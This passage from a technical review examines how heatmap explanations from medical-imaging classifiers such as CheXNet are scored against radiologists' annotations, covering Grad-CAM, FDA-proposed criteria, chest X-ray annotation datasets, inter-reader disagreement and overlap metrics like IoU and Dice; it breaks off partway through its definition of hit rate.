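# Measuring the clinical usefulness of AI explanations: scoring heatmaps against radiologists' annotations of disease

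## What an explanation of a medical image is supposed to do

Hospitals use artificial intelligence (AI) systems to help read X-rays, mammograms and scans. Many of these systems output the probability that a disease is present, along with a heatmap to explain the prediction. The heatmap is a coloured overlay that shows how much each pixel supposedly influenced the prediction. Researchers usually compare it with a radiologist's marking of the same image, and they consider the explanation good if the warm colours cover the disease.

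Papers on the subject often call the radiologist's mark a "pathology annotation". This is a box, outline or point that an expert placed on a finding, which is a visible sign of disease on the image, such as a lung nodule or a pleural effusion (fluid around the lung). "Pathology" here means the finding itself, though elsewhere in medicine it means the study of diseased tissue. "Reference annotation" is a clearer name, since the mark is the standard for the comparison. An image-level label records only that a finding is present somewhere in the image.

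### From an image to a probability

Many classifiers learn from image-level labels alone, because such labels take little work to produce. In *CheXNet*, Rajpurkar, Irvin and colleagues (2017) trained a well-known example on 112,120 chest X-rays from 30,805 patients. Software had assigned each image up to 14 labels, such as pneumonia and effusion, based on the written radiology reports, so nobody had to mark the disease on the images for training.

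CheXNet is a convolutional neural network, which passes an image through many layers of small filters. Each filter responds to a visual pattern and outputs a feature map, a grid of numbers for how strongly the pattern appears at each position. By the last layer, the grid is coarse and the patterns are complex. The network then averages each final feature map over all positions, multiplies each average by a learned weight, and adds up the results. This sum is the score $S$ for the finding, and a sigmoid function, $1/(1+e^{-S})$, turns it into a probability.

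Training adjusts the filters and weights to make the probability $p$ agree with the label. The penalty is proportional to $-\log p$ when the finding is present and to $-\log(1-p)$ when it is absent. Neither term includes the finding's location, so a network that detected pneumonia from a hospital's marker in the corner of the film would not be penalized for it, as long as the marker predicted the label.

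### From a probability to a heatmap

Averaging discards position, but Zhou, Khosla and colleagues (2015), in *Learning Deep Features for Discriminative Localization*, showed how to recover it. Their method, class activation mapping, reverses the order of two sums. At each position, take the value of every feature map, multiply it by that map's weight, and add. This gives one number per position, and together those numbers make up the score:

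$$M_c(r)=\sum_k w_{ck}\,f_k(r),\qquad S_c=\sum_k w_{ck}\sum_r f_k(r)=\sum_r M_c(r)$$

Here $f_k(r)$ is the value of feature map $k$ at position $r$, $w_{ck}$ is that map's weight for class $c$, $S_c$ is the score for that class, and $M_c$ is the class activation map. The formula leaves out a constant term and the division by the number of positions. Stretching $M_c$ to the size of the image produces the heatmap.

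A made-up network has two feature maps on a 2-by-2 grid. The first has a 4 in the top left cell, the second has a 3 in the bottom right, and all other cells are zero. Their weights are 2 and −1, so the class activation map has 8 in the top left, −3 in the bottom right and zeros elsewhere. The average over the four cells is 1.25, which the sigmoid turns into a probability of about 0.78. The map accounts exactly for this last step of the computation, but not for the earlier steps. Each cell of the final grid draws on a wide area of the original image, so a high value in a cell does not prove that the evidence was at that exact location.

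Zhou and colleagues tested their maps on everyday photographs. They drew a box around the largest region above 20% of the map's maximum and compared it with boxes that people had drawn around the objects. Their best version, trained without boxes, had an error rate of 37.1%, against 34.2% for an older network trained with boxes and 26.7% for another box-trained network similar in design to theirs. The test measured how well a network could locate objects without training on their positions. Scoring a medical heatmap against a radiologist's annotation is the same kind of test, but researchers now use the result to judge an explanation.

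Class activation mapping works only on networks that end in averaging and a single weighted sum. Selvaraju, Cogswell and colleagues (2016), in *Grad-CAM*, removed that restriction by computing the weights from gradients. A gradient here is the rate at which the class score would change if one value in a feature map changed slightly. Grad-CAM averages the gradients over all positions of a feature map, uses the average as that map's weight, adds up the weighted maps, and sets any negative total to zero:

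$$\alpha_k^c=\frac{1}{Z}\sum_{i,j}\frac{\partial y^c}{\partial A_{ij}^k},\qquad L^c=\mathrm{ReLU}\Big(\sum_k\alpha_k^cA^k\Big)$$

Here $y^c$ is the class score before its conversion to a probability, $A^k$ is feature map $k$, $Z$ is the number of positions, and ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. On a network that ends the way CheXNet does, the weights match those of class activation mapping up to a constant factor.

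Selvaraju and colleagues dropped the negative values because those positions probably belong to other classes, and because localisation got worse when they kept them. This is a drawback for diagnosis, because the heatmap leaves out evidence against the finding. In the made-up network, the −3 lowered the probability from 0.88 to 0.78, but the heatmap shows only the one warm corner.

Grad-CAM heatmaps are also coarser than they look, because interpolation smooths their contours. The original ones were 14 by 14 cells, and some networks give only 7 by 7. On a chest X-ray 35 centimetres wide, each cell of a 7-by-7 map is 5 centimetres wide, which is wider than any lung nodule. Chest X-ray classifiers also usually predict several labels at once. In *Explainable Artificial Intelligence in Biomedical Image Analysis*, Dagnaw, Zhu and colleagues (2025) warn that gradients for different labels in such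 networks run through the same feature maps, which can make it unclear which region belongs to which label.

Occlusion is older and needs no access to the network's interior. Zeiler and Fergus (2013), in *Visualizing and Understanding Convolutional Networks*, slid a grey square over a photograph and recorded the probability of the correct class at each position. The value for a patch $i$ is then the drop it causes:

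$$h_i=p(\text{image})-p(\text{image with patch } i \text{ hidden})$$

In a photograph of a Pomeranian with a tennis ball, hiding the dog's face made the probability of "Pomeranian" fall sharply, and the network's top answer became "tennis ball". In a photograph of a car, the most active feature map responded to the lettering on the bodywork, but the prediction depended most on the wheel. So a region can strongly activate a network without being what its answer depends on.

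Occlusion has to run the network again for every position of the square, whereas Grad-CAM needs one forward pass and part of a backward one. Putting a grey square on an X-ray also creates an image unlike anything in the training set. The two methods agree only loosely. Across 2,510 photographs, Selvaraju and colleagues found a rank correlation of 0.254 between Grad-CAM and occlusion maps, compared with 0.208 between class activation mapping and occlusion maps. Some disagreement is expected because Grad-CAM uses the effect of tiny changes inside the network, while occlusion uses the effect of removing part of the picture.

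### Why clinicians see heatmaps at all

In *Exploring Radiologists' Expectations of Explainable Machine Learning Models in Medical Image Analysis*, Ketabi, Wagner and colleagues (2026) surveyed 26 radiologists and 20 trainees. Most wanted a model to be explainable so that they could use it with confidence and trust. Other common reasons were to understand and validate the features behind an output, and to express a degree of certainty in the written report. About half had no significant experience with machine learning, so few of them could have judged a heatmap by how the software made it.

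Trust alone is an odd goal, because a clinician can trust a bad model. In *Explainable artificial intelligence in medical imaging*, a review for radiologists, Durak and colleagues (2026) describe the aim as calibrated trust, in which clinicians neither follow recommendations blindly nor dismiss them reflexively. They also want explanations to help investigate errors and expose models that reach correct answers for the wrong reasons. Their examples include classifiers for pneumothorax (a collapsed lung) that relied on the chest drains doctors insert to treat it. Such a classifier does well on patients who already have a drain and badly on the untreated patients who need the diagnosis.

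Heatmaps have helped developers find problems of this kind. Zech and colleagues (2018), in *Confounding variables can degrade generalization performance of radiological deep learning models*, trained a network to identify which hospital system an X-ray came from, and used activation maps to see which parts of the image influenced its predictions. These included laterality labels, which mark left and right. Selvaraju and colleagues used heatmaps to find a similar problem outside medicine, and then corrected it. Their classifier for "doctor" and "nurse" scored 82% on a test set, but Grad-CAM heatmaps revealed the flaw by highlighting faces and hairstyles. In the training photographs, 78% of the doctors were men and 93% of the nurses were women. After they rebalanced the photographs, the classifier scored 90% on a more balanced test set.

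A heatmap in the right place is not necessarily reassuring. The case for CheXNet's heatmaps rests on six example images captioned by a radiologist. One shows a patient with a right-sided pneumothorax and a chest tube, and the radiologist wrote that the model detected the abnormal lung. It may have, but the tube presumably runs through the same side of the chest, and the heatmap is too coarse to show whether the model relied on the lung or the tube.

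### Four criteria from FDA researchers

Good and bad explanations can therefore look alike, and for years few researchers measured the difference. Durak and colleagues cite a systematic review of 490 radiology studies from 2016 to early 2021. Of these, 179 included an explanation method, and only one used a formal measure of its quality.

The question also matters to regulators. Radiology accounts for 77% of the AI-enabled devices that the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has cleared, according to *Closing the Trust Gap in Medical Imaging AI*, a trade-press article from 2026. Four FDA researchers proposed a way to assess explanations in June 2025. Lago, Zamzmi and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating Explainability*, set out four criteria:

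- **Consistency:** similar inputs should give similar explanations, even with some noise or a slight rotation.
- **Plausibility:** the explanation should agree with what an expert would expect, for instance by covering the annotated lesion.
- **Fidelity:** the explanation should reflect what the model's prediction depends on. Many other authors call this faithfulness, the term used from here on.
- **Usefulness:** the explanation should help a clinician perform a task better or faster.

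Lago and colleagues put usefulness last because testing it requires clinicians' time, whereas researchers can test consistency, plausibility and faithfulness on existing data. Only explanations that pass these three tests would go on to human studies. They also designed a scorecard to accompany a product. Its descriptive half covers the explanation method, the intended user and task, known limitations, and how the developers validated the method, and its quantitative half reports the results on the criteria. The framework sets no pass marks, and according to a disclaimer in the journal version, *Evaluating Explainability* (2026), the framework is not FDA policy.

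Their worked example uses 150 synthetic mammograms, half of them with one lesion. Because the images are synthetic, each lesion's exact position is known, so the annotations are not in doubt. The model was a lesion detector, not a classifier like CheXNet. The researchers trained it on lesions of 7 millimetres radius in fatty breasts, where it perfectly separated images with lesions from those without. They then made the test harder by using lesions of 5 millimetres.

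They compared two heatmap methods, Ablation-CAM and Eigen-CAM. Ablation-CAM switches off one feature map at a time and uses the resulting change in the model's class score as that map's weight. *Eigen-CAM* (Bany Muhammad and Yeasin, 2020) introduced the second method, which extracts the main pattern of variation across the feature maps (their first principal component) and does not use the class score.

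To test consistency, the researchers changed the simulated radiation dose or rotated the image, in one case by a substantial 50 degrees. Both methods' heatmaps shifted noticeably, although the model's accuracy stayed stable. On plausibility, Ablation-CAM matched the true lesion position significantly better than Eigen-CAM. To test faithfulness, the researchers scrambled the model's layers and, separately, masked the warmest region of each heatmap and ran the model again. Accuracy fell when they masked Ablation-CAM's region but stayed largely intact when they masked Eigen-CAM's, which suggests that the model had not depended on Eigen-CAM's region. *Evaluating Explainability* includes the caveat that accuracy can fall for reasons other than a change in the model's reasoning.

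Eigen-CAM was likely to do worse in this comparison. Bany Muhammad and Yeasin present it as robust to classification errors in the network's final layers, which is an advantage for locating objects. But a heatmap that an error doesn't affect is nearly useless for explaining why the network made that error. *Grad-CAM for Visualizing Attention Regions of PCA and SVM Layers* (2025) also notes that Eigen-CAM does not reflect contribution to the class prediction. The example shows that the criteria can separate a method tied to the network's output from one that isn't, but it doesn't show whether they could do the harder task of ranking two methods that both use the class score.

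Lago and colleagues did not test usefulness. They hold that only studies with medical professionals can assess it, for example by having the professionals do the same task with and without the explanation. Usefulness also depends on the task. Lago and colleagues point out that a relevant explanation for rating breast density would cover the dense tissue. *Closing the Trust Gap in Medical Imaging AI* observes that when estimating a child's bone age, there is no single abnormality for a heatmap to cover.

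### The inference from overlap to usefulness

An overlap score is any number that compares a heatmap with a reference annotation. It directly measures plausibility. Treating a high score as evidence of clinical value assumes that a plausible heatmap is also faithful, and that a heatmap that is both is useful.

Plausibility is some evidence of faithfulness when the model is accurate and the finding is the only thing in the image that could reveal the answer, because a faithful heatmap should then cover the finding. But drains, markers and scanner differences can also reveal the answer, and some heatmap methods favour conspicuous structures whatever the model computed. Lago and colleagues describe a classifier that separates sick from healthy patients using patient information printed in the background. A heatmap over that text would be faithful but implausible. Durak and colleagues worry more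 about the opposite case, a heatmap that covers the lesion but reflects little of what the model learned, because nobody can tell it from a faithful one by inspection.

This makes the proposed order of testing a little awkward. A faithful method applied to a flawed model would score badly on plausibility and could be eliminated before any clinician could notice the flaw. It's impossible to tell from a low overlap score whether the fault is in the heatmap method or the model.

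A heatmap that faithfully shows what the model relied on is not necessarily useful. A radiologist who has already seen a large effusion may gain nothing from a heatmap that highlights it. A misplaced heatmap might help more by leading the radiologist to doubt a wrong prediction, but only if misplaced heatmaps tend to accompany wrong predictions and the radiologist reacts to them.

Even the claim that overlap shows plausibility depends on the annotation. Lago and colleagues acknowledge that radiologists also use the tissue around a lesion to judge it, and suggest eye-tracking as one way to record that context. A tight outline of the lesion excludes the surrounding tissue, so a heatmap that included it would score lower.

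## Choosing the annotations to compare against

An overlap score depends on the reference annotation as much as on the heatmap. Researchers who score heatmaps usually take their annotations from a public collection, whose makers have already decided what shape to draw, who should draw it and what that person should know beforehand.

### The shape of the mark

A box is quick to draw, but it nearly always includes some healthy tissue. An oval lesion that touches all four sides of its box fills $\pi/4$ of it, or about 79%, so a heatmap that covered the lesion exactly would still leave about a fifth of the box empty. Long, thin objects fill even less of their boxes. *PadChest-GR* (Coelho de Castro, Bustos and colleagues, 2024) provides boxes for chest X-rays from a Spanish hospital. Its boxes for feeding tubes and pacemakers are large because a rectangle has to span the full height and width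 of a winding tube or wire, and most of the area inside is ordinary chest.

An outline follows the edge of the finding, so it takes longer to draw and only works if the annotator can see an edge. An ellipse is about as quick to draw as a box but leaves out the corners. A single point in the most representative spot is quicker still, but it has no size, so two experts can agree on it while disagreeing about how far the disease extends.

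Annotators also have to decide how many marks to make. When shadowing affected a wide area of lung, the PadChest-GR radiologists sometimes drew several small boxes around individual patches and sometimes drew one large box around everything. A heatmap that filled the gaps between patches would score well against the large box but poorly against the small ones.

Collections of eye images often contain much finer outlines. In *Explainable Diabetic Retinopathy Classification Using Vision Foundation Models*, Verma, Krishna and colleagues (2026) scored heatmaps for diabetic eye disease against IDRiD, a collection in which experts had marked the pixels of microaneurysms (tiny bulges in the blood vessels), haemorrhages and exudates (deposits that leak from the vessels). Similar pixel masks exist for tumours on brain scans. When an image contains several kinds of lesion, whoever computes the score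 must also choose whether to compare the heatmap with one kind or with all of them together. Verma and colleagues included a score for a combined mask.

### What the annotator knows beforehand

ChestX-ray14, which supplied the images for training CheXNet, includes a small set of boxes marking disease. To make them, Wang, Peng and colleagues (2017) picked 200 examples of each of eight findings, as they describe in *ChestX-ray8*, the paper on the collection's first version. They gave a radiologist each image with a keyword, such as "pneumonia", and the radiologist boxed only that disease. The paper mentions 1,600 examples on 983 images, but Qiu (2026), in *Rethinking weakly supervised localization on chest radiographs*, counts only 984 boxes on 880 images in the released file, with between 79 and 180 boxes for each finding.

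The keywords came from software that searched the written reports, and it made mistakes. When Wang and colleagues tested it on another collection of reports that people had labelled by hand, 90% of all the findings it reported were correct, but only 66% of the pneumonias were. Qiu also cites a radiologist who reviewed about 700 images from ChestX-ray14 and one other collection and found the labels mostly 10 to 30 percentage points less reliable than the documentation stated. A radiologist who receives an image with the word "pneumonia" will look for something to put a box around, and Wang and colleagues describe no step for rejecting a wrong keyword. Some of the boxes may therefore mark the area that looks most like pneumonia in a chest without it.

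The annotators of CheXlocalize, a set of outlines on X-rays from Stanford Hospital, also knew which findings to look for, but their labels came from a better source, since five radiologists had agreed on the labels for the test images. The PadChest-GR radiologists also saw the patient's previous X-ray, when there was one, and a sentence from the original report. Some of those sentences stated the location, such as "Infiltrates in the right upper lobe persist". Two annotators who have read that sentence will agree more closely than two who have only the image.

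In *REFLACX, a dataset of reports and eye-tracking data for localization of abnormalities* (Bigolin Lanfredi, Zhang and colleagues, 2021), five chest radiologists read frontal X-rays with no report, earlier image or clinical information. For each X-ray, they dictated a report while an eye tracker recorded their gaze, then chose findings from a list and drew an ellipse around each one. They graded their certainty for every ellipse, from "unlikely" (below 10%) to "consistent with" (above 90%). When a shadow could indicate either of two conditions, they gave one ellipse both labels.

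It is not clear whether annotators should know the diagnosis before they mark an image. An annotator who knows it is less likely to miss the finding or mark a harmless shadow. But a classifier usually has only the image, and a radiologist who has read the report may mark something that nobody could have found from the image alone.

### How many people draw, and who settles disagreements

Adding a second annotator doubles the cost but shows how much the annotations depend on personal judgement. Only one radiologist drew each box in ChestX-ray14. In REFLACX, all five radiologists read the same 109 X-rays in two pilot rounds, then each read about 500 different ones alone, so most of the images have a single reader.

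CheXlocalize has two complete sets of outlines for its test images. Two radiologists with 18 and 27 years of experience drew the reference set. Three others, certified in Vietnam with 9, 10 and 18 years of experience, followed the same instructions to draw the second set and also marked a single point for each finding. Qiu notes that the collection's documentation doesn't describe any checking of one reader's outlines against another's.

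The largest of these collections, *VinDr-CXR* (Nguyen, Lam and colleagues, 2020), uses different labelling procedures for its training and test images. Seventeen radiologists drew boxes on 18,000 X-rays from two hospitals in Hanoi, without clinical information. Three of them independently read each of the 15,000 training images, and the published file includes every box with a code for the radiologist who drew it. The 3,000 test images also had three readings each, but two radiologists with more experience then reviewed them, discussed the differences and decided on the final labels. Only these final labels are public, so anyone scoring heatmaps on the test images cannot see where the radiologists disagreed.

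The choice of procedure probably changed which diseases count as present. Interstitial lung disease (scarring or inflammation of the tissue around the air sacs) appears in 1.0% of the training images and 7.4% of the test images, and atelectasis (collapsed lung tissue) in 0.4% and 2.9%. Yet the share of images with no finding is similar, at 71% and 68%. The training figures are based on majority votes, which drop any finding that only one of the three radiologists marked, while the senior reviewers could keep such a finding. The two groups of patients may also differ.

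PadChest-GR grew out of a much larger collection. Bustos and Salinas (2019), in *PadChest*, had published more than 160,000 images with labels, 27% of the reports labelled by physicians and the rest by software. For PadChest-GR, two of 14 radiologists independently drew boxes for each finding on a subset, and a fixed list of rules then picked one of the two versions as official:

1. Prefer the version that has any boxes at all.
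2. Prefer a version that lies at least 80% inside the other.
3. Prefer the senior radiologist's version.
4. Prefer the version with more boxes.
5. Prefer the version with the smaller total area.

A random draw settled the remaining 7%. These rules are sensible, but when one radiologist thought a finding had no particular location and the other drew a box, they always selected the box. The second and fifth rules also favour smaller annotations, so the official boxes are probably tighter than a typical radiologist's. This matters for coarse heatmaps, which lose points for extending beyond the box. The rejected versions are public, so researchers can check how much the choice affects a score.

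| Collection | Size | Mark | Annotators | What they knew | Handling of disagreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChestX-ray14 | 984 boxes on 880 X-rays | Box | One radiologist | The label | None, with one reader |
| CheXlocalize | 902 X-rays, some without findings | Outline, plus a point in the second set | Two radiologists, then three others on the test images | The labels | Two separate sets |
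| VinDr-CXR | 18,000 X-rays, most without findings | Box | Three radiologists, plus two reviewers on test images | The image only | Training: all boxes kept. Test: reviewers decide |
| PadChest-GR | 4,555 X-rays, a third without findings | Box | Two radiologists | The report and earlier X-ray | Fixed rules pick one version |
| REFLACX | 2,616 X-rays | Ellipse with certainty | Five radiologists on 109 images, mostly one on the rest | The image only | All readings kept |

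The totals can mislead, because scores for individual findings rest on far fewer images. Chapagai, Gurtatta and Cambria (2026), in *Can saliency maps flag chest radiograph classifier errors at a new hospital?*, compared three of these collections and listed only 18 cases of pneumothorax among the 3,000 VinDr-CXR test images. The collections' labels also don't match well, so to compare lung lesions across hospitals, they had to count "mass" or "nodule" in one collection as "lung lesion" in another.

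### How far experts differ

The usual measure of agreement between two regions is intersection over union (IoU), the area they share divided by the total area they cover. It is 1 for identical regions and 0 for regions that don't overlap. In PadChest-GR, the median IoU between the official boxes and the other radiologist's was 0.530. For two boxes of the same size, an IoU of 0.53 means that each covers about 69% of the other.

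Even this figure leaves out some of the disagreement. About 6,200 findings have official boxes, but only 5,242 also have a second set. For most of the rest, the other radiologist presumably drew no box.

Clumsy drawing is not the main reason the radiologists' annotations of findings overlap so little. The REFLACX radiologists also drew a box around the heart and lungs on each X-ray, and the average IoU between pairs of radiologists for those boxes was about 0.92. Size explains part of the difference, because the same slip lowers the IoU more for a small region. Moving a 30-centimetre square sideways by 1 centimetre lowers its IoU with the original position to 0.94, but moving a 3-centimetre square by the same amount lowers it to 0.50. Many findings also lack the chest's clear borders. Bigolin Lanfredi and colleagues found that the radiologists' agreement on which findings were present was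 fairly low too, though in line with similar studies.

Of the ten findings in CheXlocalize, the two groups agreed most on an enlarged heart, with a mean IoU of 0.720. Much of the disagreement was about size. Qiu compared 1,294 pairs of outlines and found that the second group's outline had a median of 0.68 times the area of the reference outline and was larger in only 15% of pairs. Two outlines with that ratio cannot reach an IoU above 0.68, even if the smaller one lies entirely inside the larger. Both groups had the same instructions, so the reference group apparently judged disease to extend further.

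Radiologists agreed more closely on the general location of findings. Chapagai and colleagues report that the second group's single points fell inside the reference outline for 89% of 520 findings, though this is an easy test when the outline surrounds a whole heart. Qiu found that radiologists' boxes scored higher than the same boxes moved to other positions for at least half of the findings tested.

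The same problem occurs outside chest X-rays. Zeng, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Inconsistency between Human Observation and Deep Learning Models*, studied AI systems that diagnose drowning from CT scans of the dead. Four radiological technologists marked 150 images from 25 people who had drowned, using the autopsy and radiology reports as a guide. A supervisor with 14 years of experience commented on every annotation, and each technologist then revised their own. After the revisions, one of the four still marked significantly smaller areas than the others.

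Zeng and colleagues kept the differences instead of averaging them, because radiologists had approved all the annotations as ones that "may not be precise but could be correct". This let them show how much the choice of annotator affects the result. For one of the models, the same heatmaps had a median IoU of 0.42 against the technologist who drew small areas and 0.52 against one of the others. A paper that used only one annotator could have reported either number, and readers couldn't have known how much it depended on the annotator.

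### What scoring against an annotation assumes

Many diseases don't have the location and edge that scoring a heatmap against an annotation assumes. In PadChest-GR, 11.7% of the findings have no box. Osteopenia (low bone density) appears on 13 images and has one box, and kyphosis (a rounded upper back) appears on 103 and has eight. Radiologists were also told to draw nothing for diffuse findings whose boxes would cover more than half of the image. VinDr-CXR has boxes for 22 findings, but its labels for diagnoses such as tuberculosis and chronic obstructive pulmonary disease apply to the whole image.

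Annotation collections treat pneumonia differently. ChestX-ray14 has boxes for it. VinDr-CXR lists it as a diagnosis without a location, PadChest-GR omits it because it depends on clinical context, and the main CheXlocalize comparison excludes it for a similar reason. A researcher can therefore use ChestX-ray14 to measure how well a heatmap "localises pneumonia", even though the people who built the other three collections did not think this could be determined from an X-ray. Average overlap scores cover only the diseases that someone could mark, which are also the ones that suit heatmaps best.

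Scoring heatmaps against these annotations also assumes that the evidence for a disease covers the same area as the disease itself. This assumption fails most clearly for an enlarged heart. The annotation covers the heart, but radiologists usually judge its size by comparing its width with the width of the chest. A classifier that did the same might depend mainly on the heart's left and right borders and the edges of the ribcage. A faithful heatmap would then highlight only a few narrow strips and score badly. The CheXlocalize radiologists agreed more closely on this finding than on any other, so experts can agree closely on an outline that doesn't describe the evidence well.

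The reverse problem affects diseases with many lesions. A classifier can correctly detect diabetic eye disease from a single haemorrhage. If its heatmap highlights only that haemorrhage, the explanation is correct, but the heatmap will cover a small part of a mask that combines every lesion in the eye. The resulting low score would reflect how much disease the patient had.

Annotations also leave out context and the absence of normal features. Radiologists recognise a pneumothorax, which is air between the lung and the chest wall, partly because the fine markings of normal lung are absent near the edge of the chest. An annotator can outline the empty space, but it only counts as evidence by comparison with the normal markings elsewhere. Zeng and colleagues explain that no single sign proves drowning, and that the diagnosis rests on several nonspecific findings together and on ruling out other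 causes of death. An annotator can't show with an outline that another cause has been ruled out.

The eye-tracking data from REFLACX give some idea of how much radiologists look outside their annotations. Bigolin Lanfredi and colleagues turned each radiologist's gaze into a map and correlated it with the same person's ellipses, where 1 is a perfect match and 0 is no relation. The average was 0.380, compared with 0.326 for a map of where radiologists look on an average X-ray, so the gaze on a particular image added only a little. Radiologists search the whole image for other diseases too, so this doesn't prove that the tissue outside the ellipses influenced the diagnosis. They were most likely to be looking inside the relevant ellipse about 2.5 seconds before they mentioned the finding.

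An X-ray without the finding has no annotation for it. When a classifier wrongly reports a nodule, the heatmap has no correct region to highlight, so its IoU is zero whichever region it highlights. Overlap can therefore distinguish good explanations from bad ones only for patients who have the disease, although a doctor would also want help with false alarms.

Finally, an annotation is an opinion, and treating it as "ground truth" ignores the annotator's uncertainty. The REFLACX radiologists recorded their doubts, but this information is easy to lose later. In *LEMON*, a method for explaining models that combine images with text and other data, Qin, Sloan and colleagues (2026) merged all of the ellipses for a finding into one region, so every pixel in it counts the same, however unsure the radiologist was. Using a consensus annotation removes some mistakes, but it also hides the cases in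 which reasonable experts would draw different edges. Scoring each heatmap against every annotator separately, as Zeng and colleagues did, keeps these differences and requires no further annotation.

### When a firmer standard exists

For some diseases, a test other than the image can confirm the diagnosis. *AI for interpreting screening mammograms* (Jiang, Gandomkar and colleagues, 2024) used 856 biopsy-confirmed cases of breast cancer. Two radiologists, each with more than 20 years of experience, drew boxes around the cancers. They knew that every case contained at least one cancer and had pathology reports that named the affected breast, but they still disagreed about the location in 54 cases (6%).

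Firmer standards, such as biopsy and autopsy, improve the label much more than the outline. A biopsy proves that a piece of tissue was cancerous, but it doesn't show where the tumour's edge is on a mammogram. In the drowning study, autopsies made the diagnosis more certain, but the four technologists still had to decide where the signs of drowning began and ended.

Biopsies also limit which patients a collection can include. Doctors take them only from people with something suspicious, so a cancer that nobody has noticed doesn't enter the collection as a cancer. For 729 of their cases, Jiang and colleagues had an earlier mammogram that two radiologists had read as normal. Experts who reviewed these mammograms judged that about a quarter of the cancers had been visible and the original readers had missed them. Other cancers had left signs too slight to act on. A collection that relied on biopsies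 from the earlier round of screening would have counted those women as healthy. For many common findings, such as a small pleural effusion, no doctor would take a biopsy.

A CT scan comes closer to a reference standard for location because it shows the chest in three dimensions and can reveal a nodule that a rib or the heart hides on an X-ray. But the patient needs both scans within a short time, which adds radiation and expense. Patients who get both are also likely to be sicker or harder to diagnose than average. Someone then has to transfer the nodule's position from the CT to the X-ray. If even an expert who knows where the nodule is can't see it on the X-ray, it's not obvious that a heatmap should have to highlight it.

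Synthetic images, such as the FDA researchers' mammograms, remove all uncertainty about where the disease is. But they are less realistic, because real tumours vary and can distort the tissue around them. A heatmap method that does well on synthetic images may do worse on real ones, and researchers would need annotations of real images to find out, even though those annotations disagree.

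## Turning a heatmap into an overlap score

A heatmap gives every pixel a number, whereas a reference annotation only divides the pixels into inside and outside. To reduce the two to a single score, researchers usually follow these steps:

1. Resize the heatmap to match the image.
2. Normalise its values to a common scale.
3. Choose a threshold and keep the pixels above it.
4. Turn those pixels into a region, such as a box.
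5. Compare the region with the annotation.
6. Average the results over many cases.
7. Resample the patients to get an interval around the average.

Some scores use the heat values directly and skip the third and fourth steps. Authors rarely state their threshold or their rule for drawing the box, although Qiu found that either can change a result by more than most reported differences between methods.

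### From heat values to a region

Chapagai and colleagues used bilinear interpolation to enlarge their network's 10-by-10 grid to the image's width of 320 pixels, giving each new pixel a weighted average of the nearest cells. Faruqui and Dubey (2026) instead shrank the annotations to the heatmap's grid in *Explanation-Aware Learning for Enhanced Interpretability in Biomedical Imaging*. Shrinking the annotations avoids making up values between cells, but a lesion smaller than a cell can grow to fill it or vanish, depending on the rounding.

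Some heatmap methods produce a separate value for each colour channel, and some of these values are negative. In *Ground Truth Evaluation of Neural Network Explanations with CLEVR-XAI*, Arras, Osman and Samek (2020) tried ten ways of merging the channels into one map without negative values and, for each method, reported the one that scored best.

Raw heat values also vary widely between images, so researchers rescale each heatmap separately. They either divide by the maximum or subtract the minimum first:

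$$\bar s(u)=\frac{s(u)}{\max s},\qquad \hat s(u)=\frac{s(u)-\min s}{\max s-\min s}$$

Here $s(u)$ is the raw value at pixel $u$. *Evaluation for Weakly Supervised Object Localization* (Choe, Oh and colleagues, 2020) found both versions in research on locating objects in photographs. The choice matters when a heatmap's lowest value is well above zero. If the values run from 0.4 to 1, dividing by the maximum changes nothing, and a threshold of 0.2 selects the whole image. After subtracting the minimum and dividing by the range, the same threshold selects only the pixels with raw values above 0.52. The two versions are identical when the minimum is zero, as it usually is in Grad-CAM heatmaps.

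Both versions remove the heatmap's overall strength. A faint class activation map means the network found little evidence for the disease, but after rescaling, the hottest pixel has a value of 1 whether the predicted probability was 2% or 98%.

The simplest threshold is a fixed fraction, such as the 20% of the maximum that Zhou and colleagues used for photographs. Choe and colleagues consider fixed thresholds misleading because the best value depends on the data and the network. Otsu's method, which Chapagai and colleagues used, sets a threshold for each heatmap from its own values. It tries every threshold and picks the one that best separates warm pixels from cool ones:

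$$\tau^*=\arg\max_{\tau}\; w_0(\tau)\,w_1(\tau)\,\big[\mu_1(\tau)-\mu_0(\tau)\big]^2$$

Here $w_0$ and $w_1$ are the shares of pixels below and above the threshold $\tau$, and $\mu_0$ and $\mu_1$ are their average values. Otsu's method needs no annotations, but it selects a region even when the heat rises gradually across the chest and has no natural edge.

Researchers can also tune the threshold on annotated validation images. In *MedicalPatchNet*, Wienholt, Kuhl and colleagues (2025) chose the threshold for each finding that gave the highest average IoU on the 234 validation X-rays in CheXlocalize. ChestX-ray14 has no separate annotated images for tuning, because all its boxes are in the official test set. If researchers tune on those boxes, the score is partly fitted to the annotations it is measured against.

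Tuning is also a little odd when the heatmap is meant as an explanation. The heat comes from the network, but the edge of the region then depends on where radiologists drew outlines on other patients' X-rays. The coloured overlay that clinicians usually see doesn't show that edge.

If the reference annotation is an outline, researchers can compare the selected pixels with it directly. If it is a box, they often draw a box around the selected pixels too. The selected pixels can form several separate patches, and Qiu tested three rules for handling them. The usual rule is to box the largest connected patch. The alternatives are to box the patch with the hottest pixel, or to draw one box around everything above the threshold. If a patient has fluid around both lungs and the heatmap highlights both sides, the first two rules box only one side, while the third draws a single box that covers both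 sides and the heart between them.

### Scores for a selected region

Let $P$ be the selected region and $G$ the reference annotation, with $|\cdot|$ for a number of pixels. Three common scores compare their areas:

$$\mathrm{IoU}=\frac{|P\cap G|}{|P\cup G|},\qquad \mathrm{Dice}=\frac{2\,|P\cap G|}{|P|+|G|},\qquad \mathrm{IoP}=\frac{|P\cap G|}{|P|}$$

IoU falls if the region leaves out part of the annotation or extends beyond it. Qiu points out that a region $\rho$ times as large as the annotation cannot have an IoU above $1/\rho$, however well centred it is. This limit is severe for coarse heatmaps. If the selected region is a single 5-centimetre cell of a 7-by-7 heatmap, its IoU with a nodule 2 centimetres across cannot exceed 0.13.

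The Dice score for a single case equals $2\,\mathrm{IoU}/(1+\mathrm{IoU})$, so it ranks cases in the same order as IoU, but the two scores can rank methods differently when averaged over cases. Suppose method A has an IoU of 0.5 on each of two cases, and method B has 1 on one case and 0.05 on the other. Method B has the higher average IoU (0.525 against 0.5) but the lower average Dice score (0.55 against 0.67).

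IoP, the shared area divided by the area of the predicted region, doesn't penalize leaving out part of the annotation, so a single pixel inside the lesion scores 1. Qiu reports IoP but doesn't rely on it to compare methods, because a method can raise its score just by producing smaller boxes. Coverage divides the shared area by $|G|$ instead and has the opposite weakness, since selecting the whole image scores 1.

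### Scores that use the heat directly

Hit rate depends only on the hottest pixel in each heatmap. If $h_i$ is 1 when that pixel is inside the annotation for case $i$ and 0 otherwise, then over $N$ cases

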